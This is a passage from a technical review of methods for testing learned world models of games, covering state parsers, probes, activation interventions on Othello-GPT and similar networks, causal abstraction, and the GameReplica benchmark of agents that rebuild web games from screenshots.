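of the time. A test that requires the whole state to match would then reject nearly every correct copy.

A parser that is accurate on the original's frames may still misread a learned copy's frames, because the copy draws differently. If the copy has a separate renderer, the tester can use it to draw true states and check whether the parser recovers them. A model like GameNGen has no separate renderer, so people can label a sample of its frames by hand, and the tester can compare their labels with the parser's.

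### Similar pictures from very different states

Cai and colleagues used a parser to compare MASS with four other models on two-player *Snake*, played on a 48 × 48-cell board. MultiWorld, an existing model with 5.6 billion trainable parameters, generates both players' views together. B-PV is a separate video predictor for each view, and B-SL draws both views from one set of learned numbers. B-UN, the model most similar to MASS, also predicts a state and then draws it, but its state is a grid of values for the whole board instead of a record for each snake.

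All five learned from the same recordings. In the test, they started from the same position and followed the recorded actions for 128 steps, in eight held-out games with two camera views each. The parser turned each view into a 31 × 31 grid of background, food and snakes. Cai and colleagues accepted the parser only after it recovered at least 99% of the state from the real game's frames.

| Measure | MASS | MultiWorld | B-PV | B-SL | B-UN |
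|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.098 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.123 |
| State recovered by the parser | 0.764 | 0.067 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Right number of objects | 0.234 | 0.006 | 0.141 | 0.109 | 0.051 |
| Positions recovered | 0.355 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.180 | 0.002 |
| Events, F₁ | 0.552 | 0.065 | 0.542 | 0.528 | 0.007 |
| Disagreement between views (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.051 |
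| Invalid states (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.981 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 1.000 |

B-UN comes close to MASS on LPIPS, at 0.123 against 0.098, yet the parser recovers nothing from its frames. The zero could mean that B-UN lost the state, or that it kept the state and drew it in a way the parser can't read. Cai and colleagues also compared the predicted states with the real game's before any drawing took place, in 24 other games with two, four or eight players:

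| Measure | Model | 1 step | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes' heads in the right place | MASS | 99.1% | 90.2% | 72.3% |
| | B-UN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fields in use that are correct | MASS | 94.9% | 65.7% | 34.6% |
| | B-UN | 83.6% | 63.9% | 42.4% |
| All fields that are correct | MASS | 97.9% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| | B-UN | 95.9% | 91.8% | 89.1% |

B-UN puts every snake's head in the wrong place after a single step, before its renderer runs. This probably doesn't fully explain why its parser score is near zero from the start. Most of the fields in use hold the positions of 64 pieces of food, and 83.6% of the fields in use are correct, so much of the food must be in the right place after the first step. The parser would find that food in a readable drawing, so B-UN's renderer seems to fail as well. Drawing B-UN's states with the original renderer and parsing the result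 would separate the two faults.

MASS has little or no lead on several measures. Its event score of 0.552 is barely above B-PV's 0.542, and the test covers only eight games. B-PV and B-SL produce invalid states in 5.2% of steps, compared with 17.7% for MASS, but their frames retain little besides the selected player and so contain less that could be invalid. MASS's two views agree perfectly because both are drawn from the same state, which can be wrong.

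After 128 steps, B-UN even has more correct fields than MASS on both broader counts. In a two-player game, 264 of the 421 values in the state are padding for six absent players, and a model gets credit for leaving them empty. The *Scratch* benchmark had the same problem with fields that don't change.

The share of the state that the parser recovers from MASS's frames also falls over time, from 0.963 at the first step to 0.642 at step 128. Even after one step, the complete predicted state was right in only 10 of the 24 games. Cai and colleagues attribute the mismatches to several pieces of food changing at once in eight-player games, but only eight of the games had eight players, so at least six of the 14 failures need another explanation.

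One pair of rows in the comparison doesn't fit its own definitions. The appendix defines the parser score as an F₁ for the positions of food and snakes, and the position score as recall for the same positions. With a recall of 0.355, F₁ can't exceed

2 × 0.355 / 1.355 ≈ 0.52,

even if precision is perfect, but the table gives 0.764. The two rows presumably count different things. The gap between MASS and the other models is too large for this to reverse the ranking, but 0.764 does not safely mean that three quarters of the positions were right.

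Long runs are weaker evidence about the rules than their length suggests. In one test, worlds with two, four and eight snakes ran for 4,096 steps without new actions or food and never produced an invalid state. But the output format rules out many invalid states, for instance by forcing food coordinates to differ, and the runs visited only 277 to 306 distinct states before they began to repeat. A correct step counter would have made every state distinct, so if Cai and colleagues included the counter when they compared states, the model had stopped updating it correctly.

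The good results also depend on what the researchers supplied. For the large *Snake* worlds, a 157-line file generated from the real game's state format lists every field. During the tests, the researchers also gave the Logic Engine the position of new food. Hand-written code works out which objects each camera can see before the learned renderer colours them in. MASS therefore shows that a network can learn *Snake*'s rules and drawing as separate parts, but not that it could recover the state format or the division between rules and drawing from pixels.

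### When a parser decides what happened

A parser's mistakes do more damage if the system depends on it during play. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GameDirector*, put a fighting game's health points and rules in an ordinary program and used a video model to draw the fight. Every quarter of a second, a small network looks at the latest three frames and decides whether either fighter has been hit. The program then subtracts health:

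h_new = max(0, h − α · hit),

where α is the attacker's strength and "hit" is 1 or 0.

Lin and colleagues report that the program's state matches the game's rules 100% of the time, compared with 70–72% for two systems that predict the state with a neural network. But the real number of hits in a generated fight is unknown, so they used the hit detector's output as the truth. The program takes its hits from the same detector, so its hits always match. They acknowledge that the 100% shows only that the program subtracts correctly.

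The detector averaged 92.94% accuracy on recorded clips from three games. At four checks a second, it would make about 17 wrong decisions per minute of play, and some of them would change a fighter's health. Accuracy could be lower on generated frames.

The video model also has more influence on the outcome than the design suggests. If it mistakenly draws a sword passing just beside the opponent, the detector registers no hit and the program leaves the health unchanged. The drawing error then causes an error in the state, even though the rule for subtracting health is correct. For the exchange test, people would also need to mark the hits in the generated video so that the tester could feed them to the program.

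### Right answers supplied by the prompt

Existing optical character recognition (OCR) software can parse text in images. Zhuge and colleagues used it in *Neural Computers* to test their model of a command-line terminal, which starts from a first frame and a written description of the session. The frames are readable at the usual font size of 13 pixels. At 6 pixels the text blurs, but the pixel-similarity score PSNR stays high because most of the screen is empty background.

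The researchers ran the OCR program on matching real and generated frames and compared the texts. Character accuracy rose from 3% before training to 54% after 60,000 steps, and 31% of lines matched exactly. The program can lower these figures by misreading either frame, so the model's drawing may be somewhat better than they indicate.

On a test of 100 arithmetic problems in the terminal, the model showed the right answer to 4. A wrong answer could come from the arithmetic or from a badly drawn digit, since the model gets so many characters wrong. With new prompts and no change to the network, the score rose to 83.

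The prompts may explain this apparent sudden gain in arithmetic. About half of the training descriptions for arithmetic included the correct answer, to teach the model to draw it reliably. Zhuge and colleagues say the new prompts can likewise provide stronger hints or even move the calculation to an external text system. They interpret the rise as evidence that the model follows its prompt and draws the symbols it receives, but not as clear evidence that it calculates.

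In terms of the exchange test, a prompt containing the answer replaces the model's rules with correct ones and leaves only the drawing to the network. The Stateful Harness did the same when its program specified which ending a video model should show. If every new prompt contained the answer, at least 79 of the 96 original failures came from errors in the rules, and the remaining 17 came from the drawing.

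A tester could check whether the model calculates an answer or copies it from the prompt by putting a wrong answer in the prompt, say 54 for 7 × 8. If the terminal shows 54, the model is copying. If it shows 56, something in the system calculates, and the tester would still have to rule out an external program correcting the prompt.

### Video models that receive the correct state

In *PROWBench*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) benchmark the other half of the exchange test, in which a learned renderer receives the true state. They recorded scenes in which a program moves people, animals, vehicles and objects and logs every event. They converted each recording into simple control videos, for instance with a coloured box in place of each character, and generated a text description of the events. All models received the text, but different models received different controls.

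The main test has 40 pairs of a scene and a camera, each lasting five seconds. For every logged event, such as someone picking up an object, a vision-language model checked eight frames for both the action and its end result. Average success rates on these events ranged from 38.1% to 72.7% across the ten models. The table shows five of the models. Overlap is the area shared by an object's box in the video and its correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

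| Model | Interaction success | Overlap | Success weighted by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.727 | 0.325 | 0.238 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 0.669 | 0.494 | 0.330 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.652 | 0.433 | 0.280 |
| LynnReal-Omni | 0.621 | 0.518 | 0.327 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 0.381 | 0.452 | 0.165 |

LingBot-World 2.0 shows the right events most often but drops to fifth among the ten models when the score also counts where the events happen. It received the camera's path, a first frame and the text, but no paths for the individual objects, so its input could specify that a person picks up a box but not exactly where. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 puts objects in roughly the right places but shows few of the right events. CLIP, a general score for how well the video matches the text, hardly distinguishes the ten models, which all score between 24.2 and 25.7.

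The rules can't have caused these failures, because the program had already applied them correctly. The vision-language judge may have caused some, as a parser might. In a second test with 90 other pairs, success ranged from 44.0% to 80.9%. However, the researchers had used MiniMax-H3's output in choosing the scenes, and they warn that this could bias the results for that model and related ones.

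In 30-second videos, objects that left the view and came back overlapped with their correct boxes by only 0.053 to 0.131. The program kept track of these objects throughout, and the control video showed where they reappeared. The generated camera was also off by 23 to 42 degrees on average, enough to put a correctly remembered object in the wrong part of the picture. Huang and colleagues therefore don't treat the low overlap as a measurement of the models' internal memory.

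A renderer can also draw the right event on the wrong object. Coloured boxes, for example, don't specify which character from the text belongs in which box. *WorldRuler* (2026) addresses this by linking each entity in its rules to a particular 3D object and to the part of the current image where that object appears.

### What would count as a recovered renderer

A learned renderer has recovered the original's drawing if V′(s) = V(s) for every state s, including states that no recorded player reached. Good pictures of ordinary play are much weaker evidence that it has done so.

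In the key-and-chest game, suppose that every recorded player with the key opens the chest immediately on arrival. Almost all frames of cell 5 in which the player has the key then show an open chest. A learned renderer that receives the whole state could learn to draw an open chest whenever the player has the key, whereas the original renderer ignores the key. To expose the difference, the tester sets the place to cell 5, the key to "yes" and the chest to "shut", and asks for a picture. Changing only the hidden fields must not change the picture at all.

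Cai and colleagues tested their renderers in eight games, using true states from recordings held out of training. PSNR ranged from 23.7 for *Tron* to 40.2 for *Frogger*. For *Snake* it was 38.8 over the whole picture but 29.4 on the pixels that show objects, where the squared error was almost nine times as large. The held-out states came from the same kind of play as the training data, so the test doesn't cover unusual combinations like a key and a shut chest.

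In a 3D game, the tester should also place the camera where no recorded player looked from. The learned part must then work out which surfaces hide others and how large each appears. MASS can accept new cameras, but its hand-written code computes both of these, so its success with them is not evidence that a network learned to do so.

Altered maps test whether the renderer has learned how the game draws walls or has memorised particular rooms. The tester moves a wall or changes its texture, loads the new map into the original program and uses the program's frames as the reference. PlayGen2 would pass only part of this test, because it keeps its training map's wall style on unfamiliar maps. Bamford and Lucas's results on larger *Sokoban* boards are stronger evidence that a renderer can learn how a game draws its tiles, though each kind of tile there has one fixed picture and the renderer has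 little to learn beyond those pictures.

*PROWBench* can't establish recovery in this sense, because its scenes have no original frames with the finished look. Two models may give the same character different appearances and both be right. The benchmark tests whether a renderer follows a given state. A recovered renderer must do this, but the test doesn't determine what its colours, textures and lighting should be.

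GameNGen offers no way to enter a state or a map, but a tester could start it with 64 frames from a DOOM level with one wall moved and check whether the wall stays in its new place as the player turns. Those frames don't show what lies behind an unopened door, so a wrong room there would not be evidence of a fault in the renderer.

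## Looking for the program's state inside the network

GameNGen has no stored state that a tester could inspect, but it has activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce the next frame. If a learned copy of the key-and-chest game opens the chest only for players with the key, its activations at that moment must differ depending on whether the player has the key. Researchers look for such differences with probes, small models that they train to predict one chosen variable from a network's activations.

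### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for the key, the tester runs the original program in an emulator and gives the copy the same frames and actions. At every step, the tester saves the copy's activations h and looks up in the emulator's memory whether the player has the key. The copy's own weights stay fixed throughout. On most of the recordings, the tester then fits a linear probe

ŝ = w · h + b,

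which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead. The remaining recordings provide the score. They should be complete sessions, because two neighbouring frames from one session are almost identical, and a probe could do well on one by memorising the other.

For a yes-or-no variable like the key, the score is the share of right answers. For a number, such as a ball's position, it is usually

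R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²,

where s is the true value, ŝ the probe's answer and s̄ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. Always answering with the average scores 0, and a worse probe scores below 0. An R² of 0.85 sounds high, but it leaves a typical error of √0.15, or 39% of the variable's standard deviation.

### Controls

A good score can come from the probe or the input instead of anything the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. The tester therefore trains the same kind of probe on other material:

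| Control | What a good score there would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels of the current frame | The variable is visible, so the network need not store it |
| Activations of an untrained network | The network's structure passes the information on without any learning |
| Real activations with shuffled labels | Something is wrong with the way the tester scores the probe |
| The last few frames and actions | A network could work out the variable without a longer memory |

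Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each input a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Shuffled labels can't measure this, because nothing learned from them applies to new data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In the key-and-chest game, a tester could assign a random label to each of the eight possible frames. A probe that learns all eight labels perfectly could have learned many other things by itself too. Hewitt and Liang found that, when predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy.

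The control with recent frames matters most for hidden state. Velocity, for example, isn't visible in the current frame but can be estimated from the last three. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed models that control a pole balanced on a moving cart. For two of the models, a probe's error on the velocities of the cart and the pole was 10–11% of the error with shuffled targets when the models received three frames, and about 130% when they received one.

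GameNGen's activations depend only on the 64 frames and actions it receives and on random noise, so a probe on them cannot predict the program's state better than the best possible predictor given the same frames and actions. If a probe on a recurrent network's activations outperforms even a strong probe on the recent frames, that is evidence that the network retains information from earlier frames.

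### Probes on Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learned to imitate Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 codes, and a transformer predicts the codes that follow. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise, as GameNGen does. The true values of the game variables came from the Atari's memory, for 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the R² of linear probes on *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For IRIS and DIAMOND, it gives the result from the best layer for each variable.

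| Probe on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The paddle and the score can be recovered just as well from raw pixels, so the near-perfect results for them are not evidence of stored state. The ball is more interesting, but its height can be recovered only poorly from either network. An R² of 0.58 means a typical error of 65% of the height's standard deviation. In *Pong*, where the picture is simpler, the ball's position can be recovered much better with linear probes, with R² of at least 0.95.

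The low scores for the ball on raw pixels may reflect overfitting rather than missing information. A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If the probe received all of them, it had more inputs than the 8,000 frames in each round of training and could easily fit accidental patterns. A program that looks for the ball in the picture would be a fairer control. The untrained network is also a weak control. It scores far below zero even for the paddle, which is readable in its input, so its random weights seem to scramble the picture in a way that a linear probe can't undo.

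Most of what the probe recovers from IRIS is available before the network makes any prediction. Probing the part that turns single frames into codes already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probing the transformer raises this to only 0.85. Zhang interprets this as a division of labour in which the transformer mainly models change over time. That is possible, but probes for the current position can't confirm it.

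A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is missing. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scores −0.27, while a nonlinear probe scores 0.91.

All the variables in the study are visible on the screen, so the results show that the networks represent what is in the picture. Any network that redraws the picture must do this in some form. The ball's velocity would be a harder target, and a variable like the key, which no recent frame shows, would be harder still.

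### Larger pushes and larger changes

A probe can also read information that the network never uses. To find out whether IRIS uses the ball's position, Zhang changed the activations in one layer by

h′ = h + α ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the predicted codes more. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the change was 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

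That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang measured change by the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For small pushes in any direction that has an effect, the KL divergence grows roughly with α². If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is

√(15/16) ≈ 0.97.

A random direction might therefore have produced the same figure, and Zhang reports no such control.

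The changes were also small. At α = 40, the divergence was about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. Changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 53% gives a divergence of 0.002. By comparison, replacing the code for the top-left part of the picture, which contains the score and some bricks, gave a divergence above 1.

Pushing the activations can change the probabilities in the wrong way. If the tester pushes towards "ball further right", the next frame should show the same scene with the ball further right by about the amount the probe indicates, and the ball should then continue from its new position. A push that blurs the ball or changes some of the bricks also raises the KL divergence. Zhang calls a push along a single direction a coarse intervention and suggests more targeted methods.

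### The directed test on Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had carried out a more demanding test several years earlier on a network that uses no pictures. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. A player who places a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own discs. The network received only the names of the squares where players moved, so it had to account for earlier flips to work out who owned a square.

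The model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that the model had not memorised the games, the team trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The team then used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that the linear probes had done poorly because of the choice of labels. Linear probes do work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

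Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by changing one square in it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then checked the network's predictions against the exact list of legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. The predictions from before the change averaged 2.68 errors against the same lists. The method also worked on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

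These results are strong evidence that the network bases its moves on a representation of the board. However, the test covers only the next move, and a copy of a game must also carry the altered state forward into later moves.

### Giving the player the key

A decisive experiment on a learned environment would combine a hidden variable with the exact check from Othello. Suppose that the copy of the key-and-chest game has a recurrent memory, as NeuralOS does. The experiment takes four steps:

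1. Build counterfactual pairs, with and without the key, in which both histories end in cell 2 with a long stretch of identical frames and actions.
2. Train a probe to read from the activations whether the player has the key. Any reader that receives only the identical stretch is right 50% of the time. If the probe is right in, say, 95% of new cases, the copy has kept the information in its memory.
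3. Take a run without the key and change the activations until the probe answers "key", with as little other change as possible. Then let the copy continue from its own frames.
4. Load the same moment in the emulator, change the value for the key in the original's memory, and play the same actions. Compare the outcomes.

Making the change in cell 2 rather than at the chest allows several checks:

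| Actions after the change | Original program | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Cell 2, as before | The change has damaged the picture |
| Right three times | A shut chest | The change makes the copy draw open chests |
| Right three times, open | An open chest | The copy doesn't use what the probe reads |
| Right three times, wait 100 times, open | An open chest | The copy uses the altered value but loses it |

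The tester should also remove the key from the network's internal state when the player has it, which should keep the chest shut. As a control, the tester repeats everything with random changes of the same size. If these open the chest about as often, the probe's direction has no special effect.

Changing the state that the probe found is more informative if it alters the copy's behavior than if it doesn't, because a lack of effect has more than one possible explanation. The copy may store the key in two places, so changing only one might have no effect. The probe may also have found an unused trace of the visit to the alcove while the copy relies on something else.

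GameNGen needs a different version of the experiment because it recomputes its activations from the frames at every step. A change to the activations disappears after one frame unless it alters the picture. The tester would have to edit the frames instead, for instance by repainting the ammunition counter from 50 to 20 in all 64. If the player then fires and the next frame shows 19, the model has continued from the altered value. The tester can't make this kind of edit for a key that no frame in the window shows.

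### Causal abstraction

The general form of this experiment, causal abstraction, treats the program as a simplified description of the network. The two must agree both when they run undisturbed and after someone changes a variable.

The translation φ for an equivalent state already satisfies φ(f′(z, a)) = f(φ(z), a) for every state z of the copy and every action a. Now let I_v be the operation that sets the key to the value v in the original's memory, and let J_v be a change to the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the key. Causal abstraction also requires

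φ(J_v(z)) = I_v(φ(z))

for every state z and both values of v. Changing the key in the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the key in the program. If both equations hold, the network and the program stay in step through any later actions.

This works even for the list program, which has no flag for the key. J_v can add the step up from cell 2 to the list or delete every such step, and the later behaviour is right in both cases.

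Testers often copy activations from another run instead of pushing them along a direction, which keeps the inserted values realistic. They take the part that should hold the key from a run in which the player has it, insert it into a run in which the player does not, and count how often the outcome matches the program's outcome when the player has the key. The tester must choose the part using some runs and test it on others. The translation from activations to program state should also be simple, because a sufficiently complicated one could compute the program's rules itself and make it look as if the network had learned them.

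The equations also show that a probe tests only whether the present state is readable, not whether the network updates it correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with the cart and pole by using the true state as the internal state and adding noise to the rule that predicts the next one. Probes still scored R² = 1 because each true state remained readable, but the controller that relied on the predictions performed worse and worse. Similarly, the activations of the Manhattan taxi models seemed to encode location, although the models' map was wrong.

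Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also measured the updates. They had a model predict its own internal state for several steps from the actions alone, then compared the prediction with the state it computed from the real observations. For TD-MPC2, a model that learns to control simulated machines, the agreement after ten steps was 97.4% when the model received the true positions and velocities, but 29.6% when it received pixels. It could still solve its tasks from pixels, so good performance didn't require accurate prediction. High agreement isn't sufficient either, because an internal state that never changes is easy to predict. They tested only models that predict internal numbers for control, not video generators, but a tester could make the same comparison in any copy with a recurrent state.

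### One rule or many local ones

A network can use the right state and still compute it very differently from the original program. An ordinary Othello program applies one general rule to every move. It searches in all eight directions from the new disc for trapped discs and flips them. Researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT found more piecemeal rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result.

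The researchers' best guess was that the network combines many such local rules, though they couldn't rule out a general algorithm working alongside them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them represent the board layout. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. But the dispute is mostly about how the network works out the layout, and a network could do that with either local rules or a general algorithm.

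A network that uses many local rules could still have a state equivalent to the program's. If the rules gave the right board after every possible game, the translation φ would exist, just as it does for the list program. In practice, a mistake in one local rule may appear only in an unusual position, whereas a mistake in a general rule tends to appear all over the board. At an error rate of 0.01% per move, about 0.6% of 60-move games would contain an illegal prediction.

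Finding the state also doesn't reveal which rules the network applies to it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, for example, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Probe directions learned from one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as effectively as directions learned from that other game. The network represented the board in largely the same way under both sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues also found a separate signal in the middle layers for which game was in progress. Changing this signal switched the rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening, while a matched control change did not.

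### What a model of orbits learns from a little new data

Probes depend on how the tester chooses to describe the state, as the labels in Othello showed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test that doesn't depend on that choice. They train a network further on a small set of new examples whose answers depend only on the state, then look at how the network extends those answers to other inputs.

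A tester could label each of the twenty states in the key-and-chest game 0 or 1 by coin toss, show the copy a few labelled histories, and ask it to label others. As in the compression and distinction tests, histories that lead to the same state should get the same label. Histories that lead to different states should often get different labels when the test is repeated many times with new coin tosses.

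A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for giving the same label to move histories that lead to the same board, no better than an untrained transformer, which scored 0.71. It scored 0.62 for separating different boards, while the untrained transformer scored 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output whole boards, many of the boards were wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. These results are consistent with the good results of probes on single squares, because a probe that is wrong on 1.7% of squares, with independent errors, gets all 64 squares right only a third of the time.

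Their main experiment was about planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions in different solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's theory, these positions follow from the masses, the relative positions and the velocities, with a force of

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r. The team trained the transformer further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

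They also trained the model on the size of the force in 10,000 systems and used software to search for a formula that matched the model's answers. In five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all wrong, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). For a reference model that received the true state, it found Newton's formula every time.

The reference model had an advantage because the transformer had to infer each planet's mass from positions alone, and a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. This may explain some of the errors in the size of the force, but not why three of the five formulas leave out the distance. Predicting the orbits doesn't require the force. Each planet follows an ellipse, so a network can fit a curve to the earlier positions and continue it.

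In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the network determines which method it learns. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. With only the last two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the measurements of the ellipse. The network with 100 positions predicted the orbits more accurately, even though the probes recovered the force from it less accurately.

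Liu and colleagues rely on probes for this conclusion. Their simulations keep the sun's pull at a given distance the same in every system, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. The probe could be reading a by-product of that position. A tester could find out by overwriting the force inside the network and checking whether the planet's path bends by the amount Newton's law requires.

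## Judging a program written from observed play

Some systems copy a game by writing source code instead of training a network to draw frames. Mind-Studio, for example, wrote programs from recorded Atari play. Readers can inspect the variables and rules in such a copy directly, so they don't need a probe to find its state. If a program for the key-and-chest game contains the line `if action == "open" and has_key`, they can see that it stores whether the player has the key and that the chest opens when a player with the key tries to open it. But the code doesn't show whether the original game follows the same rule.

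### From rival rules to a tested program

A careful learner, whether a person or a language model, can work in five steps:

1. Probe the original and record what happens, including actions that do nothing.
2. List rules that fit everything recorded so far.
3. Find a sequence of actions for which these rules predict different results, and play it in the original.
4. Delete the rules that predicted wrongly. Repeat until one is left, then write the program.
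5. Run the program and the original side by side from states that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose the recordings of the key-and-chest game show two kinds of player. Some fetch the key by the shortest route (right, right, up, down, right three times), press "open", and the chest opens. Others walk straight to the chest (right five times), press "open", and it stays shut. At least three different rules fit both outcomes: the chest opens if the player has taken the key, if the player has returned to an earlier cell (stepping down from the alcove returns them to cell 2), or if the player has taken at least seven actions before "open".

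One run without the key separates all three: wait, wait, right five times, open, left, right, open.

| The chest opens if | At the first "open" | At the second "open" |
|---|---|---|
| the player has taken the key | shut | shut |
| the player has come back to a cell they had left | shut | open |
| at least seven actions came before | open | open |

In the original, the chest stays shut both times, so only the key rule fits. The run needs both presses because a single press has only two possible results, which can't distinguish three rules. Two presses have three possible results, since the chest can open at the first press, at the second, or not at all. Distinguishing twenty candidate rules would take at least three such runs, since two runs have 3² = 9 combined results and three have 3³ = 27.

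A false rule can still go undetected if nobody listed it. For example, the program might let the key work only if the player hasn't already tried the chest without it. This rule fits both recordings and the extra run. A side-by-side test in step 5 would expose it if the player pressed "open" without the key, fetched the key and pressed "open" again, because the chest would then open in the original but not in the program.

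### Copying web games through screenshots

In *GameReplica* (September 2026), Qiao and colleagues tested the whole process, from probing to a working program. The benchmark has 25 web games, including *Sokoban*, *Reversi* and the Tower of Hanoi, each at five levels of difficulty. Level 1 keeps only the minimum rules. Level 4 adds a new mechanism, such as a lock that needs a key, and level 5 has a larger board and more rules for scoring, step limits or losing.

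The agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It can click, type, drag, scroll and reset the original game, but it receives only screenshots because the game runs in a separate container. Within two hours, the agent must deliver a playable web page and a list of the game's rules, each marked as confirmed, inferred or unknown. It can load its own page through the same interface and compare the two games.

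Each copy gets three scores out of 100:

- For stated rules, a language model compares the agent's list with a reference list and gives each reference rule full, half or no marks.
- For implemented rules, a language model reads the agent's code and decides whether each reference rule is there, with no half marks.
- For appearance, a language model compares screenshots of the two games against a checklist, again with half marks.

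Gemini 3.6 Flash gives the verdicts and GPT-5.6 Sol reviews them. All six models in the main comparison ran in the same agent software, Claude Code, and made three attempts at each of the 125 tasks. The overall score is the average of the three attempts.

| Model | Stated rules | Implemented rules | Appearance | Overall | Overall, level 1 | Overall, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 68.6 |
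| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 43.0 | 46.6 | 42.2 |
| Grok v4.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 17.8 | 25.2 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Deepseek-Flash | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The table doesn't show the best that current models can do, because newer models have since appeared. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, is newer than GPT-5.5. Scores also depend on the agent software. Claude Opus 4.8's overall score ranged from 58.2 to 71.6 across five agent programs.

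Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 3.5 points lower on harder levels, while the four weakest models lost between 33% and 63% of their level 1 scores. GPT-5.5's overall score changed less than its scores for rules. Between levels 1 and 4, its score for implemented rules fell from 45.8 to 28.4 and its score for stated rules fell from 31.9 to 17.3, while its score for appearance rose from 62.2 to 65.2.

To find out where attempts went wrong, Qiao and colleagues had a language model compare failed attempts with a successful one at the same game and level. In the five weaker models, most of these failures began during exploration, before the agent had written any code for its copy. The most common fault was writing scripts to decode the screenshot files pixel by pixel instead of looking at the pictures, which accounted for 36 of Deepseek-Flash's 60 failures and 23 of Grok v4.5's 52. Other agents misread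 the rules or started writing code too early.

More probing didn't produce better copies either. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 49 requests to the game server per task, and Deepseek-Flash averaged 288.

### What the three scores measure

The score for implemented rules comes from reading the code, not from playing both games with the same inputs, so a judge can find the right check in a program and miss the situation in which it fails. For example, the version of the list program that stores only the last 64 moves checks for the key, and a judge might well pass it, but the chest stays shut if the player waits too long.

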